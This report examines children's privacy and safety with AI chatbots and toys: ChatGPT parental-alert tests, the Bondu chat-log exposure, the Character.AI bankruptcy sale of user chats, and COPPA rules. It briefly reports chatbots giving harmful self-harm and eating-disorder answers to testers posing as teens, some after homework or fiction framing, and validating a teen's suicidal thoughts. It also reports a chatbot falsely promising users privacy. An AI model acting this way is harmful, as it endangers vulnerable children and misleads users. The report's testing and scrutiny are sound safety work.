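Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaigning research group known until this year as the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In October, the group set up four pairs of parent and teenager accounts, one pair each in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland. Each teenager's account gave the user's age as 13. The researchers linked each teenager's account to the parent's, left it alone for at least a day, and then asked 30 questions on the free version of ChatGPT, starting a new conversation for each. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm.

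The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test ended. Two of the three alerts went to the Irish parent. All three concerned suicide and self-harm, and no parent received an alert about eating disorders.

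The accounts got the same questions, so something else explains the difference, perhaps the country, the reviewers on duty, or luck. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail. If two of four accounts get an alert, the true alert rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. But the test shows that a linked parent can't count on getting an alert.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran a larger test, described in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety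 Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) puts the total at two alerts for 450 prompts.

The British and Irish results don't fit that explanation very well, because those accounts were new and still produced alerts within minutes. Perhaps OpenAI's system varies by country. The new American account in the four-country test produced no alert. If the Institute, which is also American, used American accounts, the two tests agree. People outside OpenAI can't check, because they can't see which conversations reached a reviewer.

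OpenAI disputed the Institute's findings and defended its process for linking accounts. On the four-country test, it said it was reviewing the findings and argued that researchers don't apply the method consistently across AI products. That is a reasonable objection to comparing ChatGPT with its rivals, but it doesn't explain why two of the four parents heard nothing.

Even an alert system that never failed would miss much of what parents fear, including bad advice from the chatbot, because it looks for signs of danger in the teenager and doesn't assess the chatbot's answers. In the four-country test, researchers rated 49 of the 120 first answers as harmful. They kept asking in the other 71 tests, often saying the question was for homework or fiction, and by the end 98 of the 120 tests had produced a harmful answer. The testers were more determined than an ordinary thirteen-year-old, so these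 figures don't show how often teenagers get such answers.

### The case for reading the conversation

Parents can't help with a problem they don't know about. During the Cambridge project, a three-year-old told the toy, "I'm sad." It misheard, said it was a happy little bot, and suggested they continue the fun. If the child had been alone with the toy, no adult would have known that she was sad or that the toy had missed it. The researchers recommend keeping AI toys in shared family spaces, where parents can hear. This lets parents supervise without requiring the company to keep a transcript.

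Older children can explain more clearly what is wrong, but the chatbot may make things worse. Driscoll and colleagues cite a court filing suggesting that ChatGPT validated the harmful thoughts of a teenager who later died by suicide, and gave details of methods. Internet Matters used profiles of two fictional children to test three popular chatbots over 17 days. When a tester posing as one of them asked about restricting food, a chatbot filtered out its own reply, then said in its next message that some deleted content isn't really dangerous. In the charity's survey, two in five children who used chatbots had no concerns about following their advice. A child who trusts bad advice has no reason to report it, so a parent may have to find it.

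Oversight can also protect privacy. A parent who reads the transcript can notice that a toy keeps asking where the family lives or has saved the name of the child's school, and can then delete the record or put the toy away. US law relies on parents to consent to data collection from children under 13, which is hard to do sensibly if they never see what is collected.

OpenAI has taken this side, at least for emergencies. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* reports that the company acknowledged a tension between teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy, and committed to favouring safety when they conflict.

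### The case for leaving it private

Children change what they tell an AI when they know a parent will read it. A fourteen-year-old who knows that her father sees every word will not ask ChatGPT whether what her boyfriend did was normal, and she may not ask anyone else. The adolescent who worried about ScribeBot described much the same thing, as did the Scottish children who would have told their speakers less if relatives or strangers could see what they said. So a parent who reads everything may see only homework questions and not learn that anything is wrong.

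This matters more with age, partly because teenagers have more that is their own business, and partly because they need practice handling risks before they leave home. Driscoll and colleagues cite research suggesting that relying too much on restrictions can hold back children's ability to regulate themselves.

Privacy matters most to children whose parents might hurt or reject them. A gay teenager who has told only a chatbot about his sexuality could be thrown out if his parents read the conversation, though some parents would take the news well. A child whose stepfather hits her has even more reason to fear a transcript, since it could show him that she has been asking for help.

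Narrow alerts don't solve this. If a girl says she wants to die because of what happens at home, her parents still get the warning. OpenAI's reviewers might guess from the conversation that a parent is dangerous, but she may not have said so, and they can't visit the home to check. Teenagers must agree to link their accounts, but that rule is weak protection against a parent who can take away the phone. Several parents in Driscoll and colleagues' interviews had a better idea for such cases, which was for the chatbot to suggest a helpline or a school counsellor too, since some children can't turn to their parents.

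### How much is enough?

The case for letting parents read a child's conversations weakens as the child gets older. A five-year-old has little to hide from her parents and can't judge a toy's answers, so letting them read the transcript takes little privacy from her. But it also gives the company a reason to store the transcript, so listening from the same room is better when parents can do it. By 15, routine reading is hard to defend without a specific reason to worry, and most parents should get little more than an alert about danger to life. The years in between are harder to judge, and the age at which a parent should stop reading surely varies from child to child.

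Parents have little reason to monitor a child's chats secretly once the child is old enough to understand an explanation. British data-protection standards for children's services call for an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring. Openness is also more practical, because a teenager who discovers that a parent has been reading her chats learns to hide the next ones.

Driscoll and colleagues propose keeping children's conversations private by default and giving parents access only for a stated purpose and a limited time. If the chatbot detected something worrying, it would alert the parent and prompt a short talk with the child. The parent could then see more for a while, with the child's knowledge, and access would be reduced again once the problem had passed. This seems sensible for a family that gets along. Nobody has tested it, the researchers didn't ask any children what they thought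 of it, and it does little for a child who is afraid of the parent receiving the alert.

Any arrangement also depends on the teenager staying on the account the parent has linked. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as belonging to adults and used them over many days. ChatGPT never moved them to its version for teenagers, even after testers said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this. A fifteen-year-old who finds her parents' monitoring unbearable can therefore open a second account with a false date of birth, and her parents would get no alerts from it.

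## How children's conversations reach strangers, advertisers and buyers

When a company keeps a child's conversations, they may reach people whom neither the child nor the parent chose. A security failure can expose the transcripts to strangers, an app can pass details about the child to advertising firms, and a new owner can acquire the whole archive. Bondu's plush toy is the clearest recent example of a security failure. The bankruptcy of Character.AI could give a new owner a far larger archive.

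### The open console at Bondu

On 29 January 2026 the security researcher Joseph Thacker reported that he and Joel Margolis had signed in to a web console at Bondu, an AI toy company, with an ordinary Google account. They could read families' conversations with the company's toy. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, puts the number of exposed logs at more than 50,000.

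The researchers didn't need to hack anything, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. A secure console has to check who a visitor is and then which records that visitor may see. Google could confirm that someone owned a Google account, but Bondu's console apparently never checked whether the account belonged to the child's parent or a staff member.

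PhoneArena's *Researchers find that a new children's AI toy might be putting them* reports that the transcripts came with children's full names and birthdays, the pet names they had given their toys, their likes, dislikes and favourite snacks, and the "objectives" parents had set for their child's development. HotHardware also mentions family details. Parents had probably typed in much of this when they set up the toy.

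These records included children's full names and dates of birth, so a stranger reading them would have known who each child was. The smaller details could be just as dangerous, because a man who knows a girl's birthday, her favourite snack and what she calls her toy can talk to her as if he were a friend of the family.

It is harder to say how many children the exposure affected, because one child could have produced many of the 50,000 logs. If each child had one conversation a day for two months, and each conversation made one log, the logs would come from about 830 children. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reported that the transcripts came from virtually every child who had used the toy.

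Bondu's policy of keeping transcripts until a parent deleted them made the failure worse. Under a 90-day limit like Curio's, the flaw would have exposed only about a quarter of the conversations of a child who had used the toy steadily for a year.

Bondu shut the console quickly after the researchers reported it, and said it had found no evidence of misuse by anyone else. That is reassuring only if its server logged every visit, so that staff could check whether unfamiliar accounts had opened transcripts. Without those logs, they would have found no evidence even if misuse had occurred. The two researchers are the only outsiders known to have read the conversations, so the documented harm is the loss of privacy, though more serious harm remains a risk.

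The discovery also raised questions about which employees could read what children said. In a letter to Bondu, Senator Hassan quoted an explanation that the "whole team" shared customer support work, "so they all had access". Locking outsiders out of the console does not limit what employees can read. Staff helping a parent with a faulty speaker rarely need to read the child's conversations.

Bondu advertised "safety and behavior systems" built over 18 months of testing, but Malwarebytes points out that the company's account of safety did not mention security or privacy. A company can carefully control what a toy says and still fail to protect what children tell it, so a parent who checked Bondu's safety claims before buying would have learned little about how it handled children's conversations.

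### What advertisers can learn

Advertisers can learn about a child without seeing a transcript of the child's conversations. Phone apps, including those parents use to manage toys, often contain ready-made components from analytics and advertising companies. These components can send a device identifier to an outside server each time someone opens the app. A company that receives the identifier from a toy app can guess that the phone's owner has a young child. If a shopping app sends the same identifier, the company can link both apps to the same phone.

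The privacy policies of Bondu, Miko and OpenAI all list outside recipients of data, so each could allow children's conversations to be shared, though to varying degrees. A supplier that only counts how many people use an app is less worrying than a partner that can use the data for its own purposes, but parents often can't tell from a policy which kind of company receives the data.

Researchers can find out what an app sends by running it on a test phone, recording the phone's internet traffic and seeing which companies' servers it contacts. This provides good evidence about which identifiers leave the phone but weak evidence about conversations, because a toy's recordings normally go to the maker's server, and nobody watching the phone can see what that server passes on later. Finding a tracker in a toy's app therefore doesn't prove that an advertiser received a child's words, and the company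 may still share those words if its app has no tracker.

A chatbot company could also use conversations for advertising without giving them to anyone. An advertiser might ask to reach people who talk about losing weight, and the company's software could identify them from their chats. The Scottish boy who expected Alexa to show him adverts for "anti-crying material" was imagining roughly this kind of advertising.

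This is one reason the sale of Character.AI worried consumer groups. The opening bidder was due to get the company's accounts with advertising networks along with the app, the AI models and the users' chats (Rijo, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers, which trade in personal information, could exploit the chats, but it did not report that anyone had done so (Rijo, *What the therapist bot heard*, 2026).

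Character.AI's privacy policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Few teenagers would notice that, read literally, this rules out selling data for cash but not exchanging it for something else of value, such as advertising services.

### Character.AI's archive comes up for sale

Character.AI's users talked with its characters for weeks or months, and the company stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. When the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, the archive covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors.

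The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) gives the fullest account of the archive's contents. Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, sometimes with characters posing as therapists or physicians. Some chats, including some with children, were sexually explicit. The company linked each chat to the user's profile. It also kept risk scores for flagged users, which may have helped it protect people, but anyone who obtained the archive could use the scores to find the most vulnerable users quickly.

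The figure of 2.1 million probably undercounts children. It covers US accounts whose users had declared that they were under 18, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). It therefore leaves out children who claimed to be adults and children in other countries. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

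The company filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business deal with its debts, and often sell its assets, under a court's supervision. In November it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder, or "stalking horse", for its consumer business. The bidder offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities, which set the minimum for the auction.

Smirks and Pangs, the opening bidder in Character.AI's auction, had existed for one day. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial sponsor confidential, arguing that disclosure could reveal the sponsor's investment strategy, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The judge let the bid stand on condition that the backer be named. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup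 Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Without that name, the states could not have investigated who would control the conversations.

Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, backup bidder Immersive Holdings can buy the platform.

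Two days before the announcement, Hong had reported that minors' chats would be part of the auction. Character.AI now said that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs. The company objected to calling the deal a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner would keep the platform running and existing users would keep their characters and chat histories.

This is a substantial concession, and the company has a point about continuity, since an adult who has spent a year writing a story with a character may well want the story to continue after the sale. But the concession's value depends largely on how the company will decide whose data to leave out, which the announcement doesn't explain.

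The exclusion would most obviously miss children who claimed to be adults, unless the company's software has identified them. Every user who was 17 when Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in 2025 will also have turned 18 by the end of 2026, when the company expects to complete the sale. If "under-18 users" means people who are under 18 now, the conversations these users had as children could go to the buyer. In a filing that Hong quotes, the attorneys general seek a broader exclusion that covers chats users "created when they were minors" as well as other sensitive chats.

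### Why a privacy promise may not bind the buyer

A privacy policy is a promise by the company that wrote it. If an investor buys the company's shares, the company remains the same legal person and usually has to keep its promises. Smirks and Pangs is instead buying Character.AI's assets, and an asset buyer normally takes on only the obligations it agrees to. Character.AI is also asking to sell "free and clear" of claims and other interests, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy courts approve such sales because buyers pay more when they don't inherit the seller's liabilities, and the extra money goes to the seller's creditors.

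Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November included added assurances from Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and minors, but that these would lapse when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after the sale closed. The contract also called for a court order that let the chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and freed the buyer from liability for earlier conversations.

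That contract came before the auction, and the price and the treatment of minors' data have since changed. The company now says Smirks and Pangs is committed to Character.AI's high safety and privacy standards. A commitment in a press release is much harder to enforce than one in a contract or court order.

Character.AI's main legal argument is that its users had already agreed to this. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a news summary by the anoni.net community, reports that the company says its privacy policy permits the transfer. The policy does allow the transfer of personal information if the company is sold. But Smalley reported that the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an independent expert to advise the court.

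The Trustee's office also pointed to the date of the policy, which Character.AI had updated on 1 July 2026 while looking for a buyer. Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, the policy that counts is the one in force on the day a company files for bankruptcy. If that policy forbids passing personal information to outsiders, the company can sell the information only if the sale fits the policy, or if the court approves the sale after appointing a privacy ombudsman and finds no sign that it would break other laws. A sale is much easier to justify if the policy already allows transfers to a buyer.

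A girl who confided in a character in 2024 did so under an earlier version of the policy. The Trustee's office therefore wanted Character.AI to produce its older policies and explain whether they had mentioned a sale, how it had told users about changes, and whether it had given them enough notice. Unless the older policies already allowed a transfer, the company is relying on a permission it added in the July update, a few months before it needed it.

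According to the Trustee's filing, a chatbot also told users who asked whether their conversations were private that it would not share them "without your explicit permission". A court may decide that this reply doesn't change the policy, but it is relevant to what users reasonably expected, especially children, who were far more likely to ask the chatbot than to read the policy.

Experts and officials disagree about how far the old policy would bind a buyer of the data. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the previous policy but could change its practices if users consented, perhaps in return for an incentive. The attorneys general objected after seeing the proposed terms, arguing that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's policies or honour requests to delete data. Saubestre spoke two weeks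 before the contract existed, so she may have been describing what normally happens rather than this deal. The wording of the judge's order will probably settle the question.

### What the court can require

At the end of October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman but did not insist on one. The court later ordered the appointment at the states' urging, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a news release from Oregon's justice department (Nguyen, 2026). The US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, to advise the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy. She can recommend conditions, which only the judge can impose.

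The states had asked for conditions from the start. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft sale contract from early November left out all nine they wanted. By the end of the month, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, were asking the judge to reject the proposed terms.

| Issue | Contract of 16 November | Company's announcement of 2 December | Attorneys general |
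|---|---|---|---|
| Minors' data | No exclusion, according to the states | No under-18 accounts or their data transfer | Leave out all chats that users created as minors |
| Other users' chats | Transfer without further consent | Transfer with the platform | Leave out sensitive chats |
| Old privacy promises | Buyer makes no commitment | Buyer is "committed" to high standards | Buyer should honour opt-outs and deletion requests |
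| Resale | No limit | Not mentioned | Object that the buyer could sell the data again |

The judge could block the sale of user data or approve it with limits. For example, the judge could require users to opt in before their chats are transferred, which Saubestre considers the least that customers should get. This would respect users' choices better than any interpretation of the privacy policy. It would also exclude from the sale the chats of everyone who never saw the request, including people who stopped using the service years ago and would probably have said no.

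The court must weigh such conditions against what the company owes its creditors. Under the November contract, the order could not impose duties that Smirks and Pangs had not accepted, so a strict order might lead the buyer to withdraw. But excluding minors' accounts doesn't seem to have ruined the sale. The cash price rose from $10 million to $24.7 million even though the final terms, as the company describes them, leave those accounts out. Competition in the auction may explain the increase, and nobody knows what the price would have been with the accounts included.

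Removing names would be a much weaker safeguard. Saubestre warned that detailed chats over several months can identify people even without their names. If Character.AI leaves out 2.1 million accounts, about 19 million US accounts remain. Suppose someone mentions their birthday, a friend calls them by a first name that one person in a hundred has, and they say which state they live in. On average, and treating the states as equal in size, those three facts leave

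19,000,000 ÷ 365 ÷ 100 ÷ 50 ≈ 10 accounts.

One more detail, such as a school or an unusual illness, would often be enough to pick out one person.

The sale includes Character.AI's models, which the company trained on users' interactions. These raise the hardest question, because leaving out a child's account does not remove what a model learned from it. Jones wants the court to pause the sale of the data and the models until the court knows how the company built them. He points to cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, made companies destroy models as well as data. In 2022 WW International and its weight-loss programme Kurbo had to destroy any models built with personal information collected through the programme from children under 13. The photo app Everalbum had to destroy models built from users' biometric information.

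A model is unlikely to repeat one child's confession word for word, so leakage alone is a fairly weak reason to destroy it. Jones's better argument is that if Character.AI used children's conversations unlawfully, deleting them after training would still let the company keep and sell what it gained from them. Nobody has yet established that the use was unlawful, and destroying the models could remove much of what the buyer is paying for. The company has told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Examining those records could show whether some models were trained without children's data.

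The buyer's plans for the conversations are also uncertain. The buyer says it wants to run the platform, and no evidence contradicts this, but other companies want personal data from bankrupt firms. Google has offered Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train AI models, according to Smalley. The attorneys general also fear that Smirks and Pangs could pass the chats to a related company or a new owner without telling users.

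Faisal (2026) reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that, as of 6 December 2026, the sale still needed court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete both deals around 31 December. Until then, Character.AI holds the chats under its own privacy policy. Former users who want their teenage conversations deleted would do better to ask before the sale closes, because the new owner may have no duty to delete them.

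## United States law on children's data in conversational AI

The dispute over Character.AI's archive is largely about what the company's privacy policy allowed. For children under 13, US law also imposes duties that a company can't remove by rewriting its policy. Most of them come from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies through the detailed COPPA Rule. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which amended the rule for the first time since 2013, took effect on 23 June 2025, but companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it.

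### Which services COPPA covers

COPPA covers a commercial online service if it is directed to children or if the company has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. The current text is in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC looks at factors such as animated characters, advertising and its users' ages. A talking plush toy with an internet connection is clearly directed to children. Printing "13+" on the box wouldn't take the toy outside the rule if the company advertises it for three-year-olds, because the FTC also considers marketing.

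A general chatbot like ChatGPT isn't aimed at children under 13, so COPPA protects only users OpenAI actually knows are that young. Some services appeal to children but mainly serve older people. These services may ask everyone's age first and apply COPPA only to users who say they are under 13. The question has to be neutral, so the form can't default to an adult age or encourage children to lie.

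### When a name counts

A first name alone is not personal information under COPPA. The rule's list of what counts as personal information begins with "a first and last name", wording that goes back to the 1998 Act. But the last item covers any information about a child or her parents that a company collects online from the child and combines with an identifier. Identifiers include a device serial number, an IP address, a photograph and a recording of the child's voice. A first name therefore becomes personal information once a company combines it with one of these, which the maker of an internet-connected toy can hardly avoid doing.

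The table applies the list to Maya, the invented seven-year-old with the toy fox.

| What the toy's maker holds | Personal information? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Maya", with nothing that links it to her | No | The list requires a last name too |
| Her first name and surname, which she told the toy | Yes | A full name is on the list |
| "Maya", which she told the toy, stored with its serial number | Yes | The name is information about her, and the serial number is an identifier |
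| A recording of her asking for a story | Yes | Her voice is enough, whatever she talks about |
| "Goes to Hillside", from her remark, stored with the serial number | Yes | The same reason as for her first name |
| "Maya", which her father typed in at set-up | Probably not | It came from an adult |

COPPA regulates what a company collects from a child, but much of what a toy's maker knows about a child comes from a parent. Read literally, the rule protects a birth date less if a parent entered it than if the child provided it. A careful company would treat the date the same way in both cases, since it ends up in the same profile.

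Maya's remark that her brother Leo cried at the gate is also hard to classify. The last item on the list mentions the child and her parents but not her siblings, though the remark is arguably information about Maya as well. The case is clearer if Leo talks to the toy himself, because the microphone has then recorded a child's voice and the company needs a parent's consent for him too. The company also needs consent from the parents of a friend who comes to play, and they may never have heard of the toy. The rule makes no exception for visitors, and it is hard to see how an always-listening toy could comply with it.

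COPPA also contradicts Miko's statement that the IP addresses and device numbers in its logs contain no personal data about the child. The rule lists both as examples of personal information if they can be used to recognize a user over time and across services. A company may collect such an identifier without consent if it collects no other personal information and uses the identifier only to run the service. The exception no longer applies once the company attaches a first name the child has given.

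### Recordings that a company deletes at once

Without a parent's consent, a company may use a child's voice recording to answer the child's specific request. It may not collect other personal information, use the recording for anything else or disclose it to anyone. It must delete the recording immediately afterwards and describe the practice in its online notice. The FTC had had much the same enforcement policy since 2017, and the 2025 amendments made it part of the COPPA rule. This is presumably why Amazon says that, without a parent's permission, it may process a child's Alexa recordings but won't store them.

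A request for a song fits the exception well, but a conversation can easily fall outside it when a name comes up. In 2017 the FTC said its policy did not apply when a device asks a child to say personal information aloud, such as a name. A company therefore needs a parent's consent before its toy asks a child, "What's your name?"

The exception for audio doesn't cover a company that deletes a recording but keeps the transcript. Bondu, Curio and Miko all say that they delete recordings after transcription, but a transcript or memory summary linked to a toy's serial number is still information about the child combined with an identifier. The exception suits a speaker that answers a question and keeps no record of it, but companies need consent for almost any toy with persistent memory.

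### What parents can demand

Before the toy collects anything from Maya, its maker must make reasonable efforts to send her father a direct notice. The notice must state what the company intends to collect from her, how it will use the information, and which third parties, or specific kinds of third parties, may receive it. The rule forbids confusing or contradictory material in these notices, so Miko's two accounts of where it keeps face data would be hard to defend.

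Her father must then give verifiable parental consent, which means the company has to use a method reasonably likely to show that he is her parent. He can sign a form, make a card payment, speak to trained staff or show identification. A company that doesn't disclose children's information may instead use an email or, since the amendments, a text message, with a confirmation step in either case.

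Another method is a multiple-choice quiz about the parent. If the quiz has five questions with four options each, someone guessing at random would pass once in 4^5 = 1,024 attempts on average. A twelve-year-old who could rule out two options per question would pass once in 2^5 = 32. The rule therefore also requires questions that a child in the household couldn't reasonably work out. Most of these methods are better at showing that an adult consented than that the adult is the child's parent.

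For now, when a teacher introduces a chatbot to a whole class, existing FTC guidance lets the school consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a US law firm, noted that the FTC postponed any changes on educational technology while it waited for the Department of Education to revise its student-privacy rules.

After consenting, Maya's father can ask to review any personal information the company has collected from her. He can also have it deleted and refuse further collection, though the company may then end the service. These rights belong to the parent, so a twelve-year-old can't use them herself, and the company can't withhold a conversation because she doesn't want her father to read it. The company must make sure that the person asking is her parent, a check that Bondu's console apparently lacked.

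The amended rule is stricter about data retention. Companies may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose they collected it for, and never indefinitely. They must also publish a retention policy with a deletion timeframe. Curio's 90-day limit on transcripts easily fits these requirements. Bondu's policy is harder to reconcile with them because it sets no time limit on transcripts while the account stays open. Amazon's disclosure sets no fixed period. The FTC might accept an open-ended purpose, such as letting parents review recordings, but that would make the ban on indefinite retention nearly meaningless.

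To delete information, a company must remove it so that nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business. This definition probably permits the encrypted backups that Miko overwrites about every 90 days.

A company's security duties apply whatever the parent has agreed to. The company must have a written security programme that fits its size and the sensitivity of the data, name someone to run it, and assess the risks at least once a year. Before it passes data to a supplier, it must take reasonable steps to check that the supplier can protect the data, and get written assurance that the supplier will. A competent risk assessment at Bondu would surely have tested whether an outsider's account could log in to the console.

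### Separate consent and AI training

The amendment that matters most for conversational AI requires a company to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Parents must be able to refuse that disclosure and still agree to the company's own collection and use of the information. In explaining the amendments, the FTC said that disclosing a child's information to a third party to train or develop AI, for advertising, or for money is not integral, so a parent can refuse all of these and still let the child use the toy.

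The effect of the separate consent requirement depends on who counts as a third party. A supplier that uses the information only to help run the service does not. When BabyMilu's toy sends a child's words to OpenAI for a reply, OpenAI is probably such a supplier. Keeping the data for up to 30 days to watch for abuse probably doesn't change that, since the rule treats security as part of running a service. If a model provider used the same words to train a model for its other customers, it would become a third party, and the toy's maker would need the separate consent.

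The amendment places far fewer limits on a company that trains its own models. In-house training is a use of the information rather than a disclosure, so a single consent can cover it along with the company's other uses, provided the notice mentions it. A parent who objects may have to stop their child from using the toy. Curio and Miko both deny training on children's data, but COPPA does not directly prohibit it.

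The retention limit gives some protection because companies can't store transcripts for years in the hope of training a future model on them. But the rule has no provision on models, so parents who ask for their child's data to be deleted have no clear right to have its influence on a trained model removed. The FTC has made companies destroy models only as a penalty for collecting the data unlawfully.

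### What the FTC has enforced

The Alexa case is still the closest precedent for children's use of conversational AI. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and of keeping transcripts even after parents had asked for deletion. They argued that the recordings were valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, delete data from inactive child accounts, and stop using recordings to improve its products once parents had asked for their deletion. The case indicated that training an algorithm doesn't justify keeping children's recordings indefinitely, two years before the 2025 amendments banned indefinite retention.

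The FTC lists its later children's privacy cases, and two Justice Department announcements add detail: *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co*, which concerns programmable robot toys, and *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026).

| Company | What the government alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cognosphere (video games), 2025 | Broke children's privacy law and misled players about costs and odds | $20 million |
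| Apitor (robot toys), 2025 | Its app let a third party in China collect children's locations without parental consent | $500,000, suspended |
| Disney, 2025 | Allowed the collection of data from children watching its YouTube videos without notice or consent | $10 million |
| TikTok, 2026 | Broke COPPA on a service for a general audience | $400 million, in two parts |

The Apitor case is the closest of these to an AI toy case, but it concerned location data rather than anything a child said. Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that the FTC suspended the penalty because the company couldn't afford it. Many AI toys also come from small companies, and fines they can't pay are a weak deterrent. The order's other terms probably matter more, because they require Apitor to get consent, limit how long it keeps data and delete children's information on request.

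The TikTok settlement is relevant to chatbots because it shows what can happen when a company knows that younger children are using a service meant for teenagers and adults. The government had accused TikTok of knowingly letting children under 13 use accounts on its main service. TikTok agreed to pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million once a court had entered an order. The second payment looks uncertain, since MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported in September that a federal judge had refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier order against the company.

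The FTC has so far questioned chatbot companies more than it has penalized them. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children, what they do with personal information from conversations, and how they make money from users' attention. The orders were for an industry study, and receiving one doesn't mean a company has been accused of anything. Lennett, in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, noted that the commission gave no date for finishing, and it doesn't appear to have published any findings since. None of the seven makes AI toys for young children as its main business. The FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, but in a separate matter, described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*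 (2026).

*Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes the FTC's recent enforcement on children's privacy as "somewhat routine", even though the agency calls the subject a top priority. That seems fair, at least for conversational AI. Companies have had to follow the amended COPPA rule only since April 2026, and a case can take years, so it's too early to say whether the FTC will enforce the new retention and consent requirements against companies that make toys or chatbots. Parents can't sue under COPPA, because only the FTC, some other agencies and state attorneys general can enforce it.

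### Teenagers, and children who aren't supposed to be there

COPPA protects children only until they turn 13. If a 12-year-old tells a toy about her parents' divorce, the company must have a parent's consent to collect what she says, can keep it only for a limited time, and must delete it if a parent asks. None of these federal protections apply if she tells a chatbot the same thing at 13. The FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive conduct towards people of any age, which would likely include a company breaking a promise of secrecy. It seems unsettled whether this power covers a promise that a language model made up during a conversation, as the Character.AI "therapist" did.

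The other gap concerns children under 13 who use services meant for older people. A company that bars them in its terms but never asks users' ages may not know that a particular user is nine, so the actual knowledge standard rewards it for not finding out. If a girl tells a general chatbot that she is in fourth grade and hates her teacher, the model's reply may reflect her age, but the company can argue that it had no actual knowledge because no employee read the message. ChatGPT left the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers on adult accounts after they said they were 13, and it could presumably do the same with a nine-year-old.

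A company that estimates users' ages takes on a legal risk because it learns of children it must then protect, and it may have to collect more data to make the estimates. The FTC reduced part of this risk in February 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb, it won't enforce the COPPA Rule against general or mixed-audience services that collect personal information solely to determine a user's age, as long as they secure the information, use it for nothing else and delete it afterwards. This doesn't require any service to check ages.

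### What California has added

States have moved faster than Congress. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot-safety bills and worried that a patchwork of laws would burden companies without protecting children. The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* reports that a growing number of states have laws on AI companions.

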